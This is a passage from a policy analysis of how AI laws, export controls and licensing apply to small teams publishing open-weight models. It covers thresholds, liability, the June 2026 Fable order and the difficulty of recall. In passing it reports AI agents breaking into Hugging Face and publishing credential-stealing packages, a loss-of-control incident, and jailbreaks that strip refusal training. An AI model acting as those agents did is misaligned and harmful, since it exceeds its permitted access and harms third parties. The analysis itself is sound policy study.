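| Illinois SB 315 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties fall on large developers | Similar to California | No separate rules | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; main duties and audits from January 2028 |
| China's Interim Measures | Public generative AI services of any size | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence opinion | Not mentioned | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | August 2023 |

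The Illinois penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

### One small team under each law

Suppose fifteen people with no revenue take an open model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tune it with another 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and publish the new weights for free. At V3's efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, the original training would have cost about $8 million and the fine-tuning about $320,000.

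The fine-tuning adds 4 per cent to the original compute. Under the EU guidelines, the team would become a provider only if it added more than a third, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is over eight times what it used, so the EU's rules for general-purpose models place no obligations on it.

The answer changes if the team cannot find out how much computing the original model took to train. A fixed limit of a third of 10²³ FLOP would then apply, and the team used six times that amount. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that this limit is only for teams that cannot be expected to know or estimate the original figure. The team can estimate that figure if the original developer has published the number of weights and training tokens.

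The table applies the guidelines to this base model and to a larger one that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and poses systemic risk.

| Base model | Original compute known? | Limit for becoming a provider | Result for a team using 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not a provider |
| Ordinary, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | Provider |
| Systemic risk, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not a provider |
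| Systemic risk, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not a provider |

The fixed limits are thus more lenient for the riskier project. A team that can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model becomes a provider if it adapts the ordinary model, but not if it does the same amount of work on the more dangerous one. The Commission could still argue that a smaller modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, because the one-third threshold is only indicative.

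Even as a provider, the team would have few duties, and these would cover only its own changes. The open-source exemption would remove the documentation requirements, but the team would still have to adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data it used for fine-tuning. It would not have to test whether the model could help someone attack a hospital. If the same people had instead used 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a much weaker model from scratch, they would probably be a provider, because that exceeds the indicative figure of 10²³ FLOP.

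The American state laws count the compute used for the original training and the fine-tuning together. The total is 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5 per cent of the threshold, so the team has no duties under any of the three laws. Never having formed a company would not by itself exempt the fifteen people from New York's law, because its definition of a person includes a group acting together.

The law is less clear if the base model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. California and New York count the original training when deciding whether a fine-tuned model is a frontier model. But they define a frontier developer by the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the original developer's computing doesn't count toward the team's total. If a court decided otherwise, the team would have to publish the short report and disclose serious incidents. It still could not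 incur the main penalties in either state, because it has no revenue.

In China the team would probably have no duties under the Interim Measures if it only uploaded the file. If it also ran a public chatbot there, the rules would apply from the first day, however few people used it.

### Why lawmakers spare small developers

In SB 53, California's legislature said it wanted to learn about serious risks from the most advanced systems without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that such companies might one day build models that pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another law.

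Cost is a strong reason for the exemption. The earlier testing budget for a capable model was about $161,000, half of what the fifteen people spent on computing. A company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford that. If every developer had to pay it, some small teams would give up, and the largest companies would face less competition.

The Commission makes a similar argument for people who adapt models. A spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses modify existing models instead of training their own, and that a small change shouldn't bring the full set of obligations. The Commission also values open models because they support research and outsiders can inspect them. New York's exemption for universities follows the same reasoning.

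Compute thresholds are also practical because a developer can calculate how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure in advance what a model will be able to do. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to favour ones that developers can apply early and outsiders can check.

### What the exemption misses

Governor Gavin Newsom made the main criticism of these thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, in September 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. Even SB 1047 would not have covered the fifteen people, because it applied to fine-tuning only above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

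A fixed threshold also covers less as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 5 × 10²⁴ in about 2.7 years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the same drop will take about 1.7 years. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a page of analyses from autumn 2026, predicts that models below California's threshold will soon be more capable than today's frontier models. The institute proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. That would help with large companies' smaller models, but it still wouldn't cover a team that has never trained a frontier model.

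DeepSeek's R1, for example, falls below the compute threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training its base model, V3, took only a third of that compute, and the later training added little. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, but by then its weights might have been public for months.

Compute is an especially poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo broke the model's refusal training with ten examples, for less than a dollar. A rule that starts at a third of the original compute will almost never apply to someone who removes safeguards, and a threshold low enough to cover such attacks would also cover thousands of harmless projects. A law could regulate the purpose of a modification, for example by banning the publication of models altered to assist with weapons, but prosecutors would then have to show what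 the developer intended.

New York's abandoned clause on distillation would have done little to bring small teams under the law, because the original bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total. The clause would mainly have stopped large companies from escaping the law by distilling their own models.

Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable*, criticises the EU's open-source exemption because providers themselves declare that their models are open and report their training compute, and regulators have few ways to check. He cites a review in which 97 per cent of Chinese open models had permissive licences but only 12 per cent disclosed basic information about their training data. He treats the missing disclosures as a failure to meet the legal definition of open source, but the Commission's conditions for the exemption concern the licence,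 weights, design and instructions for use. Providing a summary of training data is a separate duty, which developers of older models have until August 2027 to fulfil.

Others think the exemption is too narrow. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, concludes that the AI Act discourages people from maintaining open-source projects in Europe, partly because its definition of open source is unclear. Volunteers who can't afford a lawyer may stop publishing even if they have no legal duties. To learn that they probably have none, the fifteen people would need to understand the one-third rule, the fixed limits and the licence conditions.

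### Laws that apply at any size

Criminal law applies to a team however little computing power it uses. If members of the team used their model to break into a company's network, prosecutors could charge them as they would any other intruder. Convicting someone who only published the model's weights is much harder. In most legal systems, a person who helps a criminal is guilty only if they intended to help or knew what the criminal planned, and a developer who uploads a general-purpose model may know nothing about its future users.

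Autonomous agents make intent even harder to establish. The Institute for Law & AI believes American prosecutors have a reasonable argument for applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. But courts would have to decide whose intent counts when no person chose the target. The institute wants Congress to extend the law to developers and deployers who recklessly let agents gain unauthorised access. Recklessness would be easier to prove than intent, and the change could affect a small team that ignored clear warnings.

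Some harmful uses are illegal whatever the size of the model or the developer. The EU agreed in May 2026 to ban apps that produce fake nude images of real people, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the ban from 2 December. The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, which are models set up for a particular use. Someone who offers a ready-made "nudification" app clearly provides a system, but it is less certain that the ban covers someone who publishes only an image model's weights.

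Product liability lets injured people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would probably protect the fifteen people. A company that built their model into a paid product could be liable for the model's defects. American law varies by state, and courts have not settled whether a file of weights is a product.

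The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to organisations of any size that process personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Publishing the weights could therefore breach the GDPR if people can extract private information from them. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. But the GDPR protects privacy, so a model could comply with it and still be good at finding software flaws.

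Consumer law mainly covers businesses and the claims they make. If a company says it has thoroughly tested its model when it hasn't, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat the claim as deceptive. A consumer regulator has little basis for acting against a volunteer team that sells nothing and promises nothing. Policing claims also gives careful teams a reason to say less about their testing.

### Proving that a release caused harm

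The new state laws do little to help victims get compensation. New York and Illinois do not let private citizens sue for violations, and only California's Attorney General can seek SB 53's fines. Victims must sue under ordinary civil law, where they usually have to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

First, a victim must show which model the attacker used. Someone who runs downloaded weights at home leaves no record with the developer, and several open models may be able to write the same malicious code. The fifteen people could also blame the developer of the original model, since 96 per cent of the combined training compute went into that model.

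The victim must then show that the model made the difference. Suppose it multiplies an attacker's chance of success by R. Of every R attacks that succeed with the model, one would have succeeded anyway, so the probability that the model made the difference in any one of them is

P = 1 − 1/R.

P exceeds 50 per cent only if the model more than doubles the chance of success. In the laboratory trial with novices, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. That makes P 29 per cent, so the victim would lose if the court relied on this calculation alone. At the top of their plausible range, where R is 2.6, P rises to 62 per cent.

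Legal causation is thus closely related to marginal risk, but a civil court considers one release at a time. If ten developers each raised an attacker's chances slightly and together doubled them, none would have caused the harm under this test. For a fine-tuned model, R should also measure the improvement over the base model, which the attacker could have downloaded anyway. R would be large only if the team had added a dangerous skill or removed a safeguard that had actually stopped people.

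Courts don't always reason this mechanically. If an attacker complained in a message that every other model had refused, that would be strong evidence that the attack depended on the one that helped. The EU directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Since the directive exempts non-commercial open software, these rules would help people injured by companies more than people injured by a volunteer project.

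Lawmakers could also reduce liability. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would shield developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol, and had met other conditions. It would apply only above 10²⁶ FLOP or $100 million in computing costs, so the fifteen people would not qualify, although they would have far less money than a large company to defend a lawsuit.

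### Enforcement up to December 2026

Regulators have had little time to use the new laws. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until 2027. No fines under the AI Act's rules for these models or penalties under SB 53 appear to have become public by December 2026.

The best evidence so far concerns OpenAI's incident reports. The Institute for Law & AI reports that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian health portal.

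These gaps come partly from the law itself. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so many cyberattacks would not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. It is also unclear whether a company must report an incident involving only models it has never released.

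SB 53 has similar problems. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a rogue team stole a model and published it, the developer might not tell California until someone got hurt. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Public information doesn't show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack passed that threshold, so it may not have counted as one.

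California has started to revise the law. Executive Order N-9-26 asks state officials to recommend widening the definition of reportable incidents to include a loss of control like the Hugging Face attack. The Institute for Law & AI also wants developers to report stolen weights and near misses, even if no one was hurt, and the state to have the power to demand records and testimony. These changes would produce better warnings from large laboratories, whose models a rogue team might steal or copy.

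In her approval memo for New York's RAISE Act, Governor Hochul accepted that an incident report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may state the limits of the original developer's knowledge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces this part of the memo. Such a report could alert officials to a dangerous adaptation of a frontier model if the original developer found out about it.

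### Voluntary reviews and federal override

The US government also reviews some frontier models under unpublished voluntary guidelines. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* reports, based on press coverage, that these guidelines exclude open-weight models. If so, the review leaves out the releases that cannot be reversed, for which an early warning would be most valuable. An under-resourced team planning such a release could not use the review to get the government's help with testing.

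Despite the exclusion, the government can still test open models by other means. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and later tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. Defenders can learn from such tests what to prepare for, but tests done after a model is published cannot stop its release. It is a separate question whether governments could require earlier tests or use export controls to restrict published weights.

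In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports. He told the Justice Department in the order to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, because only Congress or the courts can override a state law.

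California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and all three states can accept compliance with equivalent federal requirements in place of some of their own. A federal override would not change the fifteen people's duties, because they have none under these state laws. But it could prevent California from passing the additional law on smaller developers that its legislature expects it may need.

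## Can a government stop a model before it is published?

A government can stop a large company from offering a model on its own servers, and the United States did so within hours in June 2026. Stopping a small team from uploading a file is much harder, because officials must learn of the plan before the upload finishes. Governments can also act earlier by controlling the chips and rented computing that a team needs to build its model. These controls mainly restrict large training runs and do little to stop a team that fine-tunes someone else's model.

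### Chip export controls

Export controls restrict which goods, technology and information people may send abroad or share with foreigners. US controls on AI are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Cremean, 2026), and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them.

Since October 2022, sellers have needed a BIS licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules define these chips by their performance and also cover the machines that make advanced chips. They are probably one reason Chinese developers have far fewer chips than their American rivals, but they did not stop DeepSeek from training V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall just within the original limits. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023.

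*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the controls may have backfired by forcing Chinese developers to build cheaper models, which they then gave away. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled under 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. By 2026 they handled about 61 per cent of traffic among the top models. But traffic depends partly on price, and nobody knows how much further Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips. CAISI still found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

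Smuggling weakens the controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is over 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls give officials no way to check who uses a chip after its sale or whether it has passed through a third country. Gaps in the rules also help buyers. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a June 2026 discussion, describes an emergency patch for a loophole involving overseas subsidiaries, and another gap, involving chip foundries, that remained open.

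Chip controls target countries, so a small team in Ohio or Berlin can legally buy or rent the chips it needs. The fifteen people in the earlier example would need 256 rented chips for about 26 days to fine-tune an open model using 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Identity checks and reports by cloud providers

A team that rents chips has to deal with a cloud provider, which could check its customers much as a bank does. The provider would ask who owns the customer and what the computing is for, then keep a record of the chip-hours. Ansari thinks the record-keeping is possible today because providers already collect the information for billing and fraud detection. He also describes a proposal for providers to set warnings for when a customer's computing use reaches fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

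President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for identity checks on foreign customers and for reports on clusters that had fast connections between machines and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could perform about 2 × 10¹⁸, or 2 per cent of that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there is little evidence of how well such reports would work against customers who lie.

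Software can help providers recognise AI training from a job's use of power, memory and network connections. Ansari cites classifiers that were right 95 per cent of the time across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, they would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are training runs that officials want to know about, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It would find 95 of the training runs but also flag 495 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. The classifiers have also not been tested on customers who disguise their work.

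Even a correct alarm would not show what the model is for, because fine-tuning a model to write legal contracts looks much like fine-tuning it to write malware. A rogue team could also lie about its purpose, split the work between several providers or use its own machines, and decentralised training may make this easier. Identity checks would be more useful after a harmful release, when investigators could search the records for whoever trained the model.

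### Chips that report their location or restrict their use

Some proposals would build the checks into the chip. To verify its location, a chip would answer a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for controlled chips. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to verify a chip's location.

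Location checks could expose a smuggled shipment, but they would not show what anyone was doing with the chips. That would require a meter on each chip that counts its operations and stops the chip at a licensed limit. One design that Ansari describes scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Thousands of blocks are harder to disable than one, but an attacker can reach each one on the chip's surface. Another design puts a single supervising processor in a sealed case, which is easier to protect but might slow the chip down.

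Nobody has a working prototype of such a meter. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia intended those counters for finding faults, and a skilled owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take between 18 months and four years, and that the new chips would need another four years to become common. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP after five and a half years and cost about $380,000. A meter set to today's threshold would miss that run, and older chips would have no meter.

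### Licences for training or release

Under a licensing system, a developer would have to show its test results to a regulator and wait for permission before training or releasing a model. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed such a system, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The United States has no such law. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created only a voluntary 30-day review of a model's cyber capabilities before release.

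China has more experience with approving models before launch. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that over 700 models had completed its filing process by the end of 2025, and they reasonably take this as evidence that advance review need not cripple a fast-moving industry. But the process covers public services and much of it concerns political content, so it is weak evidence that a regulator could recognise a model that is too good at hacking or stop a team from uploading weights.

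The number of models also limits what a regulator can test. The earlier testing budget was based on three evaluators working for two months on each model. At that rate, testing the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 would take about 430 person-years, which a large government could staff. Testing the 35,000 image-model variants that Hawkins and colleagues found would take 17,500 person-years. A regulator could therefore test new base models but would have to leave most adaptations untested.

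An under-resourced team might obey a licensing law by giving up its project, unless the state paid for the required tests. A rogue team would not apply for a licence, but the law would make it easier to punish, because prosecutors would only have to prove that it had published without one, not what it intended or what harm it had caused.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

A government can treat model weights as a controlled export instead of approving each model. BIS attempted this in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025. The rule required companies to get a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, notes that it also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American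 technology. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception to send weights to most destinations without a licence.

The rule did not cover open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that BIS thought at the time that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because anyone wanting to misuse a model would download the stronger open one instead. Every improvement in the best open model would therefore have exempted more closed models.

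As a result, a company might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but could publish the same weights worldwide without one. BIS had designed the rule to protect secrets from theft and diversion, so it did not stop a developer from giving its model away.

The rule's main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. That August, after OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that America should export the best open models. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that he opposed export controls on them.

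### The order of 12 June 2026

Ten months later, the same administration used export controls to shut down a model that no customer could download. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive work.

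Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to ChinaTalk, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned the administration about this. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to act.

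Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique over 99 per cent of the time but rejects harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Bove called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online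 after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

It is hard to judge whether the order made anyone safer, because most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. The company says the technique led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. It tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all could reproduce that code. If so, the added risk was close to zero. But officials had only just learned of the technique and may have feared that it would lead Fable to do more than this.

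The order also stretched the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A bill still before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought BIS lacked that authority. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order restricted foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

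Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order the worst kind of licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after the launch. The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were acting on safety grounds or punishing the company. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, described an earlier intervention in which the White House ordered Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos.

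### If the order had gone to a small team

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. The company also had a known address and valuable assets, and it needed the government's goodwill for later releases. Few of these conditions apply to a small team that holds a file of weights.

| | Anthropic in June 2026 | A small team about to publish weights |
|---|---|---|
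| How officials learn of the model | They helped to test its safeguards before the launch | A tip-off, or the team's own announcement |
| How the recipient complies | It switches off access | It cancels the upload and guards every copy |
| How officials check | They try to use the model | They would have to search private disks |
| Effect of an order that comes after release | Access still ends | The copies remain |

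Timing would be the main problem. A one-gigabit internet connection can carry 675 gigabytes in 90 minutes, slightly more than V3's 671 gigabytes. A team that wanted to defy the order could publish one of the largest open models before the deadline.

The law fits the small team better in one respect, because sending weights to another country transfers something of value, whereas Anthropic's customers received only answers. But American export rules generally exclude material made freely available to the public, and BIS would probably have to change this exclusion before it could ban publication itself. If it did, the threat of prison for deliberate violations might deter even a team with no money for fines, though its members would have less to fear if officials couldn't identify them.

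Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A useful chokepoint is something a team still needs and somebody else controls, such as chips for a large training run or access to a closed model that the team wants to distil. The June order would have interrupted distillation of Fable as well as ordinary use. Restricting chips or model access doesn't help against a team that already has capable weights and needs only a rented machine to alter them.

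Export controls can also encourage releases they cannot stop. The day after the June order, Z.AI released its open GLM-5.2 model and advertised that users anywhere could run it on their own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a response to the order. The order can explain the advertising, but Z.AI must have trained the model beforehand. Beijing may not always welcome such releases. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* reports that Beijing has proposed export controls that could affect China's own open models.

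### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control the spread of software through export licenses. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so federal investigators opened a criminal case against him in 1993. They dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges, and by then people around the world were using PGP. Zimmermann had also published the program's source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

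Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department for permission to publish the source code and a paper about it. The department refused permission for both, and Bernstein sued. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) describes what followed.

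A federal district court ruled that the paper and the code were both speech under the First Amendment. On appeal, a three-judge panel also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code, the version that programmers write and read. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, and the panel's opinion lost its legal force. Before the full court could decide, the government settled and let Bernstein publish.

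*Bernstein v. United States* therefore left no binding rule, though other courts adopted its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech. However, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), judges accepted that a program that broke DVD copy protection was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

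These cases suggest that licensing model weights would be difficult. The government lost control of PGP before it could finish an investigation, and its licensing rules did not easily separate dangerous products from scientific papers. But a competent programmer could write encryption software from published descriptions, whereas reproducing a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Keeping weights secret could therefore delay others for longer than the encryption rules did, if nobody leaks them.

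### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein thinks weights generally do not deserve the protection that courts gave to source code. The main purpose of weights is to make a computer do something. People read source code to understand a program, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading a model's weights. V3's weights would fill 671 million pages if printed at 1,000 numbers to a page.

Scientists might reply that weights are data, and that the raw output of a DNA sequencer is just as hard to read. Rozenshtein answers that a sequencer's output describes the world, while people mainly use weights to run a model. He accepts some exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation, though the government could still restrict this for an important reason unrelated to the message. Salib takes a similar view of model outputs. He argues that they are not the speech of any protected speaker,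 but that the First Amendment still gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak or listen.

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. So a court may block publication when the danger seems grave enough, but its order is of little use if somebody else can publish the same thing.

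In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban and bear the burden of proof. Courts also expect clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

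For weights, this might mean that a regulator had 30 days to examine a model and then either allow publication or persuade a judge to forbid it. Teams without lawyers would benefit most, because they could publish if the regulator did nothing. The June order had none of these protections. It took effect immediately, gave no detailed reasons and left the company to argue its case afterwards.

Such a system would probably still be constitutional if a court later decided that weights are speech. But thirty days may be too short to test a model thoroughly, and a judge would have to assess evidence about weapons that neither side could safely discuss in public. Research papers would raise a harder constitutional problem than weights because they are plainly speech. A government that blocked a model's release might therefore still have to let the developers explain how they built it.

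### The case against blocking releases

Opponents fear that blocking releases would damage research. According to an analysis in Just Security, universities, start-ups and most governments cannot afford to build frontier models, so they study and adapt open ones, and they would turn to Chinese models if American companies stopped publishing weights. Another Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would end open access without preventing misuse at home.

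Licensing could also concentrate power. A large company can employ lawyers and wait for approval, while a small competitor may run out of money. Officials would gain power too, and using it against a company they are already fighting raises suspicion, as the June order did.

Blocking a model can also hurt defenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mixture of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. The June order partly supports this argument, because organisations that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems lost it for at least two weeks. But Anthropic had supplied Mythos through its own service, so defenders do not always need open weights. A government could allow such access while forbidding downloads, although small hospitals and foreign organisations might struggle to get onto the list of approved users.

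In July 2026 American officials considered restrictions on Chinese open models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare reports that more than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Some signatories make money when more people run open models, though that does not make their arguments wrong. Tech Policy Press agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea, but objected that open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

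### Reserving a block for grave danger

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, takes a middle position in *Responsibility follows control*. He supports open weights and would normally allow publication. He would make developers responsible for testing their models, hosting sites for checking the origin and integrity of files, and product builders for limiting what an AI system can do without human approval. He compares this to road safety, where the law sets separate rules for car makers, drivers and the bars that serve them alcohol.

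Buytaert would block a release only if these other rules could not prevent a serious danger in time. The government would need clear evidence that the release would make a catastrophe much easier to cause than it already is with available tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophe he means mass deaths or comparable damage to society, which excludes ordinary fraud. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, but he expected one eventually would.

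A block reduces the danger less when many other teams could publish something similar. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, five teams acting alone had a 58 per cent chance of making a moderately harmful release. If a government could stop four of them, the chance would fall to 16 per cent. If it could stop only ten of 20 teams, the chance would fall from 97 to 82 per cent. A block is therefore most useful early, when few teams have the capability.

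The demand for clear evidence is hard to meet before a model is published. Few people will have studied a new capability when the first team is ready to publish it, and the best proof of danger may be an attack that uses the model. A short, mandatory delay for testing would give officials time to gather evidence without first having to prove their case, and would hold up a harmless model by only a few weeks. Amodei supports mandatory testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. However, officials could impose such a delay on a small team only if they knew that the team and its model existed.

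## What can a government do once the weights are public?

A government cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. It can make the weights harder to find, order companies to stop hosting or running them, and punish people who keep or share them. These measures can greatly reduce casual misuse, but they do much less against a skilled and determined attacker, who needs only one surviving copy. A government can also use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to fix software and strengthen other defences.

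### Why recall fails

A bill announced in the US Congress in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could work on a hosted service because the company controls the servers. A company that had published its weights could shut down its own service but not other people's copies of the model.

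Nobody can count the copies of publicly released weights. A hosting site records downloads, but one person may download the same file five times. Someone may also share a single download with a hundred people, directly or on a portable drive, and the site's figures won't include those copies.

Inspectors cannot confirm deletion either. A computer's owner can show them an empty disk but cannot prove that there is no copy on another one. Copies would survive even if almost everyone obeyed an order to delete them. Suppose 1,400 people hold a model and each has a 99 per cent chance of obeying. On average 14 copies would survive, and the chance that none did would be less than one in a million. For an even chance of eliminating every copy, each person would have to be 99.95 per cent likely to obey.

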